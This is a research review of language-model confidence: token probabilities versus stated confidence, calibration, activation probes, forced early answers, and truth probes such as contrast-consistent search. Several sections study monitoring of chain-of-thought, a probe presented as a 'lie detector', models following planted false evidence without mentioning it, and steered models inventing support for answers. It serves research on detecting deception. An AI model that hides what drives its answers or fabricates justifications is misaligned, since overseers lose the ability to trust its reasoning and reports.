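Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training made the model's calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, summarise this evidence as showing that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks before post-training, and that instruction tuning and RLHF damage that calibration even when accuracy improves.

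In *Just Ask for Calibration*, published the same year, Tian and colleagues suggested a way around the damage. They found that, for models trained with RLHF, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they estimated by sampling. Later results differed. Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities did better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among samples did better than stated confidence.

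Developers have published little that would answer this question for current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Stated confidence on hard questions

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence on the same answers from five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of five benchmarks and asked each question in five ways. They measured token confidence as the probability of the chosen answer label, then asked the model in a follow-up request to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

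The gap was largest on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each. There, the models' stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
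| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Token probability had a lower error than stated confidence for every model, although it was still off by about 50 points for Gemma. On the four easier benchmarks, the two errors were usually almost equal, and stated confidence sometimes had the lower one.

A model that claimed about 90 per cent confidence on every question would produce this pattern. It would look well calibrated where it was right nine times out of ten and very badly calibrated where it was right two times out of ten. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports something close to this habit in Qwen3-32B, which was labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidence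 values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its statements were exactly 95 per cent. In Cacioli's experiment, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7 per cent of its answers, but only 57.2 per cent were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, against 0.701 for the entropy of its first answer token.

Stated confidence sometimes performs better than token probabilities. Across four classification tasks, Merdjanovska and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.661 for Qwen3-32B's stated confidence and 0.623 for its token probabilities, both modest scores. Stated confidence was also slightly better calibrated.

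### Which confidence a model acts on

These comparisons test how well a signal predicts errors, not whether the model acts on it. If a model is allowed to decline to answer, researchers can also test how well the signal predicts when it will decline. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four answer options. They recorded both token probabilities and stated confidence, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of them.

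The raw token probabilities were far too extreme, so the researchers first applied *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a constant before softmax. They chose the constant that gave the lowest calibration error on 1,000 other questions. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Qwen and 29.3 for DeepSeek. For example, if two options' logits differ by 10, the leading option has a raw probability of 99.995 per cent. Dividing the logits by 4.1 reduces that to 92 per cent, and dividing them by 29.3 reduces it to 58 per cent.

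After scaling, the calibration error was 0.046 for GPT-4o, 0.078 for Qwen and 0.0065 for DeepSeek. The correction needs labelled questions, so comparing these figures with uncorrected stated confidence would be unfair. Scaling changes calibration much more than it changes ranking. It can't change which answers look most certain when there are two options, but it could when there are four, though the researchers treat the ranking as fixed.

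Scaled token confidence predicted abstention well. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent, and confidence affected this choice roughly ten times as much as the question's difficulty did.

To measure stated confidence, the researchers showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence correlated only weakly with token confidence, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, using both signals predicted abstention better than using either alone, even after the researchers had also recalibrated the stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore carried information about the models' decisions that token probability did not.

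Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B along a "confidence" direction. Abstention fell from 66.5 per cent at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0 per cent at the strongest push towards high. They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. This is weaker evidence for a separate sense of confidence than it seems, because they built the direction by ranking trials on the gap between the best answer's probability and the abstention option's probability. Pushing along it may simply make the model less likely to choose the abstention option.

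The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the last token before the answer. It explained 58 per cent of the variance in scaled token confidence and 39 per cent of the variance in stated confidence. Adding either measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other, so both seem to reflect only part of a richer internal state. But a probe trained on the same activations to predict whether the answer was right did only about as well as token confidence, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62.

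### Where the stated number comes from

A model might work out its stated confidence only when asked for it, or it might assess the answer while writing it and retrieve that assessment later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B. The two positions in the text that mattered were the line break right after the answer and the colon right before the confidence rating.

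Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25, compared with layers 30 to 35 for steering at the colon. A model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the line break cannot depend on any later request for a rating. In another test, the researchers took the line-break activation from a question with low stated confidence and inserted it into a run with high stated confidence. The rating fell, even though the question and answer in that run stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence runs did not have this effect.

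They also cut connections between positions. Cutting the colon's connections to the question or the answer changed about 10 per cent of the ratings, no more than in a control. Cutting its connection to the line break changed about 21 per cent. With a longer prompt, cutting the line-break connection had no effect, perhaps because the information could still reach the colon through the more than one hundred tokens in between. The evidence therefore favours retrieval as one important mechanism, but not the only one.

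The stored assessment contains more than the token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's log-probability together explained 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. This comparison favours the activations, because the probe that reads them has thousands of inputs rather than six. However, interventions at the position that produces the answer's first token left the stated confidence unchanged, which also suggests that the assessment is not just a copy of the token probabilities.

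A token probability measures how likely the model is to produce a string, while stated confidence draws on an assessment the model makes after answering. This undermines the view that the stated number is a distorted report of a real confidence given by the token probability. However, the separate assessment is not necessarily more accurate. On the trivia questions, average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

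### The same answers under a different prompt

A token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They collected answers and stated confidence from five open models on four datasets (20 settings). They then held all of this fixed and computed the length-normalised likelihood of each answer after different prompts.

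When the answers followed a bare question, token confidence averaged 0.149, with an AUROC of 0.568. When they followed the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability, it averaged 0.732, with an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, so on average it was the better signal after the bare question but not after the original prompt. In eight of the 20 settings, the better signal changed between the two contexts and the difference was statistically clear in both.

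This may be largely because probability is split between different wordings of an answer. Given only a question, a chat model might well begin a full sentence, which leaves little probability for the name alone. Kim and Kang do not claim this cause, but two of their results fit it. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess turned a deficit of 0.153 in AUROC into a lead of 0.019. When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, which leaves no room for rewording, the signal with the higher AUROC never changed.

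Stated confidence was also sensitive to wording. Kim and Kang gave models answers and had them rate their confidence in each. Where a dataset listed several correct forms of an answer, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. That gap was about twice the 0.056 difference between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

### Other ways to move a token probability

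A model's measured confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends on whether the researcher counts every possible next token or only the answer letters. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other 0.90 belongs to words such as "The" that could open a sentence, the raw confidence in A is 0.06. Counting only the four letters raises it to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60. The calibration error calculated from either figure is called token calibration error, but Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the choice of method changed it by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B under one prompt, the error was 0.891 using raw confidence and 0.066 counting only the letters.

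**Temperature.** Users can set a temperature that divides the logits before the software samples a token. In the example of Australia's capital, "Canberra" had a probability of 70.5 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 88 per cent and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 55 per cent, with no change to the model. Samples also agree more often at a lower temperature.

**Post-training.** Rewarding correct answers can make a model more decisive than its evidence justifies. If option A is right 70 per cent of the time and option B 30 per cent, a model that picks A with probability q earns an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Training can therefore push the token probability of A from 0.7 towards 1 while the evidence for A stays the same. The large scaling constants for GPT-4o and DeepSeek fit this account, but they can't confirm it without a comparison with the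 same models before post-training. Kim and Kang did test base versions of their five models. Changing the prompt shifted the comparison less clearly in the base versions, in 12 of 20 settings by AUROC, compared with 17 in the post-trained versions.

Training can also improve stated confidence. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched its share of correct answers in ten attempts. The planned experiment failed because it used only questions the model usually got right, so it had almost no examples of low confidence. In an exploratory second version with all 2,000 questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774, above the 0.701 for token entropy. But accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, so the training changed the answers as well as the stated confidence.

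Once a chain of thought contains the words "so the answer is C", the probability of "C" as the final answer mostly reflects that the model is repeating itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) encountered this problem in a preregistered comparison of token and stated confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured it in models that handle images and text. As the reasoning went on, the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers. It was also higher when the reasoning had mentioned the answer more often. Agreement among samples was almost uncorrelated with the number of mentions.

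*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) likewise found that token confidence was above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right, and that calibration worsened as the reasoning went on. Measuring earlier is a partial remedy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) did this for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 235B. On some datasets, it stopped the reasoning at 95 per cent of its length, requested an immediate answer and recorded the token probabilities. Measuring before any reasoning avoids the repetition altogether but measures something different. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the problem, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether this particular answer is right.

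Reasoning can also inflate a model's written estimates of confidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. The model overestimated their confidence by 6 per cent without reasoning and by 21.3 per cent with up to 384 tokens of reasoning.

### When each signal is the better guide

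For a short answer in a fixed format, without written reasoning, token probability usually predicts correctness better than stated confidence does, especially on hard questions. It has to be measured with the prompt that will be used in practice, because Kim and Kang found that neither a threshold nor a calibration fitted under one prompt carries over to another. When the answer is free-form, the probability of a single wording can badly understate the model's certainty, since the same answer can be worded in many ways. The last token's probability can also be far too high after a long chain of thought. In both cases, agreement in meaning across several complete runs is a safer measure, if it is practical to run the model that many times.

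Stated confidence is the natural choice when a service returns only text, provided the user has checked it on questions of similar difficulty with known answers. It is also worth using alongside token probability for predicting whether a model will answer or abstain.

Token probabilities can also be combined with stated confidence, because a stated number is itself made of tokens. If a model writes "95%", the first digit might have had a probability of 0.6 for 9 and 0.4 for 7. If the second digit is 5 in both cases, the weighted average of 95 and 75 is 87 per cent, which reflects doubt that is missing from the written number. Merdjanovska and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-32B's film-review labels, and the number of distinct confidence values rose from eight to 630. Reaching 98 per cent accuracy on the remaining reviews meant discarding 39.7 per cent of the labels with the written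 numbers, but only 28.1 per cent with the averaged numbers.

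## A forecasting model that settles its answer before it reasons

Until the outcome is known, a user can judge a language model's forecast only by the model's stated confidence and written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues compared both with internal signals in Eternis-Forecaster, a model that the company Eternis trained to predict news events. Most of their tests used EF-8B, the 8-billion-parameter version, which Eternis built from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

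The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset about events whose outcomes are now known. One question is which court would hold a rapper's first hearing. Most prompts include five news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is right. EF-8B was correct about 37 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 50 per cent.

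The researchers work for Eternis and for Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models. Both companies therefore have an interest in showing that the model and the probes work well. Goodfire's agent platform, Silico, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed its designs and findings.

### Probes that read a whole text

A simple probe takes the activation at one token. A forecast can depend on several articles and a long chain of thought, so Sarfati and colleagues used *pooling probes*, which first combine the activations x₁ to x_N of all the tokens up to some point. They tried three ways of combining them:

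- Mean pooling takes the plain average, (x₁ + … + x_N) / N.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average. The probe learns a vector q, and softmax turns the products x₁·q to x_N·q into the weights, so a few informative tokens can count for more than the rest.
- Covariance pooling learns pairs of directions, l and r, and averages the product (l·xᵢ)(r·xᵢ) over all tokens.

Covariance pooling can detect whether two features occur together. Suppose a text has two tokens, and each of two features is 1 at one token and 0 at the other. Each feature averages 0.5 no matter which token has the 1. But the product of the two features averages 0.5 if both are 1 at the same token, and 0 if they are 1 at different tokens.

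The probe then turns the pooled numbers into a probability p that the forecast is correct. A language model supplied the training labels by judging whether each answer matched the real outcome. The training penalty is −ln p when the answer was right and −ln(1 − p) when it was wrong. If 70 per cent of forecasts with similar pooled numbers are right, their average penalty is lowest at p = 0.7, so this training favours calibrated probabilities.

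Sarfati and colleagues trained probes at all 36 layers and at seven points in the text. They settled on a covariance probe at layer 21 that reads to the end of the reasoning. The scores behind that choice came from the test questions, which may flatter the probe slightly. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air:

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
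|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For EF-8B, the probe and the stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well, so the probe's only advantage was that its probabilities were closer to how often the forecasts were right. When EF-8B stated 93 per cent, it was right 70 per cent of the time, and when it stated 75 per cent, it was right 44 per cent of the time. Recalibrating the stated confidence on past forecasts could remove that advantage, and the probe had also learned from past outcomes.

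Sarfati and colleagues made the fairer comparison in a test on competition mathematics. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence, then corrected that confidence using known results. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143), but the probe was better at ranking. Its AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probabilities, the best alternative.

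The probe also ranked forecasts better in the GLM models, but this result is secure only for GLM-4.5-Air. Part of the lead could come from the text. The researchers cut the text off before the final answer, but the earlier reasoning often contained a draft answer or a probability that a probe could pick up. After they removed such cases, 423 of GLM-4.7-Flash's 2,960 test forecasts remained, and the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 forecasts remained and the lead was 0.110, clearly above zero. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance.

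### What a probe trained on outcomes detects

A probe trained on outcomes could succeed by recognising hard questions, which would reveal little about the model's own confidence.

Two results for EF-8B suggest that this accounts for much of the signal. Probes that read only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the chosen probe that also read the reasoning. All forecasts for one question share the same prompt, so the prompt-only probes could only distinguish between questions. EF-8B was also right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the articles contained the answer and 26 to 33 per cent when they did not, so a probe that detected whether the answer was in the articles would score well.

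Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether such probes need access to the model whose answers they predict. They trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer a question correctly. These worked as well as probes on the answering model's own activations in mathematics, and for two of the three models on factual questions. This is possible because models tend to fail on the same questions, and these models were right or wrong together on about 75 to 80 per cent of questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on the answering model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent on facts and none in mathematics.

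Their probes read the question before the model had answered. Researchers can control for question difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations from early in the reasoning added little beyond question difficulty when predicting success across questions, but still separated right from wrong answers to a single question. Sarfati and colleagues could have run the same test, since they had ten forecasts for each question, but they pooled all the forecasts in their scores.

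Even a probe that passes this test may detect whether the model endorses its answer rather than whether the answer is right. To distinguish the two, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models in a separate request whether they believed their own answers. The informative cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu trained a probe on correctness alone, using either mathematics or film questions, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the probe ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

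Such a probe would help identify the model's judgement of its answer, but it would not catch the model's confident mistakes. Lu kept only cases in which the model judged its answer with high confidence, so the result may not apply to typical answers. Still, together with the evidence on difficulty, it shows that the EF-8B probe's good calibration does not establish whether the probe measures the difficulty of the question, the model's own judgement, or a mixture.

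### Removing and adding evidence

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. To test this in EF-8B, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from 354 prompts and generated three new forecasts for each version. They measured how much the average stated probability shifted, and used word overlap and character sequence to measure how much the reasoning changed. They counted a change in reasoning only if it exceeded the usual variation between runs on the same prompt.

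Across 1,303 removals, the two changes had a rank correlation of only 0.22. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those (23 per cent) the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Some of these 107 may not be real discrepancies, because an average of three forecasts is noisy and can shift by 5 points without any influence from the article. Word overlap is also a crude measure of reasoning, since changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses a conclusion but barely affects the score.

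The researchers then checked whether a probe responded when the reasoning did not. They used an attention probe at layer 20, also trained on correctness, and tested it on the removals together with 489 cases in which they had added a false article. The probe's shifts correlated with the shifts in stated probability at 0.57 and went in the same direction in 84 per cent of cases. The direction matched in 78.5 per cent of the 107 removals where the reasoning stayed the same, which is why Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector.

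The comparison between 0.57 and 0.22 is uneven because only the first figure includes the added articles. The behaviour in question is also a probability that the model wrote, so the experiment shows that a probe follows this stated probability better than the wording of another part of the text does. It doesn't show that the probe is right where the stated probability is wrong.

The probe could also produce this result without detecting anything hidden. Removing the article that contains the answer makes the question harder, which should lower both the model's stated confidence and the output of a probe that measures difficulty. It would be useful to compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the prompt. If the classifier tracked the stated probability equally well, there would be no reason to call the probe a lie detector.

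Adding false evidence produced different results. For each question, Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article, and a language model judged whether EF-8B's reasoning mentioned it. EF-8B accepted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2 per cent of the questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it on another 14.7 per cent. On only 12 questions, it followed the article without mentioning it in any of three attempts. These were 2.9 per cent of the questions where the article influenced it.

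This rate isn't comparable with the 23 per cent for removals, because a model can't mention an article it has never seen. The low rate of concealment may also be specific to news articles, which the prompt invites the model to use. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned a hint in only 25 to 39 per cent of the cases where it had demonstrably influenced them.

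### Answers without reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues used the larger EF-32B to test the claim that forecasts are largely fixed before the model reasons. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, followed by the marker that opens the answer, so the model had to answer immediately. They compared ten of these *forced answers* with ten ordinary forecasts for each question.

On the main test set, the forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67 per cent of questions. On two sets of questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the figures were 64 and 56 per cent. Stated confidence was also very similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 on the main set). Reasoning improved accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the same wrong answer 72 per cent of the time and corrected it 4 per cent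 of the time.

From the token probabilities of the forced answers, Sarfati and colleagues also measured how widely the probability was spread over the eight likeliest answers. They then divided the questions into thirds:

| Spread of the forced answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They trained a classifier on this spread and a few related measures to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. It cut generated tokens by 30 to 47 per cent with no measurable loss of accuracy. A rule based on stated confidence did worse, because stated confidence reflected how hard a question was rather than whether reasoning would change the answer. This is the clearest practical advantage of an internal signal in the study, and the signal comes from token probabilities, which require no probe.

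On a third of the questions, however, the forced answer differed from the one EF-32B usually reached by reasoning. Part of that disagreement may be ordinary variation, since EF-8B's forecasts for the same question often differed from each other. But a user who took the forced answer as the model's final view would often be mistaken.

Agreement between the early and final answers doesn't prove commitment either. Someone might guess that 12 × 12 is 144, then work it out on paper and get the same answer without the guess affecting the calculation. Forced answering shows what the model would answer if it had to respond immediately. Showing that the early answer determines the later one would take an intervention such as steering.

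### Early answers in other models

Boppana and Sarfati, both of Goodfire, had already studied early answers in much larger models in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The team trained attention probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. Because the training labels record the model's choice, whether or not it is correct, these probes avoid the main problem with the forecasting probe. The team compared them with forced answers and with a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and reported any answer the text indicated.

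On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that often test recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice long before the monitor could. In one example, the probe predicted the answer with over 90 per cent confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word of reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

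Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast as the difference in how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed during the reasoning. A value near zero means the two rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of the gap remained even on hard questions. The monitor was allowed to report no answer when the text was insufficient, so some of its delay reflects its own caution rather than concealment by the model.

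The probe could also be confident early and wrong about the final choice. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, it reached 90 per cent for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Across its exam answers, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked about half as often when the probe had been confident from start to finish.

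Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, went further and changed the activations. They studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social norms and sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most.

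Steering along the probe's direction often reversed a correct answer, and did so more often than steering along random directions of the same size. Sometimes the model also invented support for the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This is evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the decision came before the reasoning, because Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the prompt, including during the reasoning and at the answer itself. Steering changed few answers in a reasoning model they tested separately. Replacing the reasoning with a misleading version also changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, so even answers that were predictable in advance could still change.

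*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found a similar early signal for actions. Before a model began reasoning, probes predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy whether it would call an external tool, but they became less accurate while it reasoned.

Learned probes aren't necessary to find an early preference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, computed it directly from the probabilities of complete answers:

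δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no).

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B simple tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, and calculated δ after each token. They counted the model as committed from the first point where δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88 per cent) and the preferred answer no longer changed. On the even-number task, this happened about 17 tokens before the answer appeared. In the other conditions, it happened an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer.

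The answer to the even-number task appeared after about 43 tokens on average, so the preference settled roughly 26 tokens into the response, after the model had started writing. The measure can also only be applied afterwards, because nobody can know at the time whether the preference will change again. It tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In a comparison task with 84.4 per cent accuracy, Zhang and colleagues found eight wrong answers that the model had committed to early. Steering changed δ but did not reliably change the model's written answer.

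Early signals are therefore strongest where a model needs little or no written reasoning, which may be true of forecasting. EF-32B gained little from reasoning, perhaps because it either found the answer in the articles or had no way to work it out.

### Better beliefs than the model uses

In games with hidden information, researchers can check a probe against a fact that the model has to infer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player tries to blend in without knowing the secret word. They trained linear probes to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and also asked the models about the same facts.

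The probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs for every hidden quantity except the secret word, one of five. The researchers could not use an ordinary trained probe for the secret word, so they compared the activations with the model's representations of the possible words instead. This difference in method may explain the weaker result.

To check whether the trained probe had worked out the hidden facts itself, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe only on the opponent's strategy, which is roughly a count of past moves. It stayed near chance on the game's equilibrium and the opponent's type, which require more than a weighted sum of the observations. The network must therefore have done some of the computation that made these two quantities readable. But the control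 rules out only a linear shortcut, and the probes learned from labelled examples that the models answering in words did not have.

The models also made poor use of the information the probes found in their activations. In about 95 per cent of the repeated games, choosing the best move according to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Steering the activations towards a different belief about the opponent changed the model's action in the expected direction in only about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In poker, the success rate for gpt-oss was around chance.

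A probe's output can therefore be more accurate than a model's words without being the belief the model acts on. The models didn't fully use their stated beliefs either. Putting the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed their moves considerably but did not consistently improve their payoffs.

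## Truth probes and whether a model believes anything

The probes in the card games each recovered one hidden fact, such as an opponent's card. A *truth probe* is meant to work on any statement, using the model's activation for the statement to predict whether it is true. Researchers could then compare what the model represents as true with what it writes. This comparison can expose a lie only if the model has something like beliefs and the probe reads those beliefs rather than facts that only its trainers know.

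### Building a probe from true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell described an early method for building a truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected about 6,000 short statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", with roughly equal numbers of true and false ones. The statements covered six topics, including animals, cities and companies. They ran each statement through a language model and saved an activation from the end of the statement, where it can reflect the whole sentence. Then they trained a small neural network on five topics to predict from the activation whether a statement was true, and it did well when tested on the sixth.

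Marks and Tegmark used simpler probes in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). For a *mass-mean probe*, a researcher averages the activations of all the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

w = μ_true − μ_false.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 0) for false ones. Then w is (2, 1), and a new statement with the activation (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 = 6. This is above 4.5, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Researchers call w a *truth direction*.

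Two averages seem to be enough to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compressed each activation to eight numbers and measured its distance from the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones. In nine models, this method's AUROC was within about 0.02 of a trained linear probe's.

### Contrast-consistent search

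Labels come from people, so they cover only what people can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* or CCS, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-no question they write two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", and run the model on both. A linear probe turns the two activations into p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), the probabilities that each text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all questions:

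L = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since it is small only if at least one of the two is close to zero. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Other pairs of values compare as follows:

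| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so training sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and reported the better one, so their reported accuracy cannot fall below 50 per cent. They also sketch a way to identify the "Yes" group without labels.

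The probe's output also does not measure the model's confidence. The pair (0.6, 0.4) is perfectly consistent but has a loss of 0.16, whereas (0.99, 0.01) has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, however unsure the model is.

One text in each pair ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", so a probe could also reach a loss of zero by detecting only that word and outputting 1 for one and 0 for the other. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

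Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The 67.2 per cent was measured after shifting each model's threshold, like the shift that repaired Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task. Without the shift, the models scored 62.8 per cent, so it accounts for about half of CCS's advantage over the raw answers.

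"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested whether CCS could recover knowledge that a model's answers did not show, by starting the prompt with questions and wrong answers to them. The wrong answers had little effect on most models. In UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This is the hoped-for pattern, but only one model showed it.

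### What else the probes might detect

Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann, two philosophers, added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". As they recall in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe would fail this way if it had learned to recognise that "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together.

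CCS uses negation in its training, but it did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to simple statements and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, so a low loss evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe has found truth. Some of the more flexible probes had learned to detect the negation itself, despite the subtraction meant to hide it.

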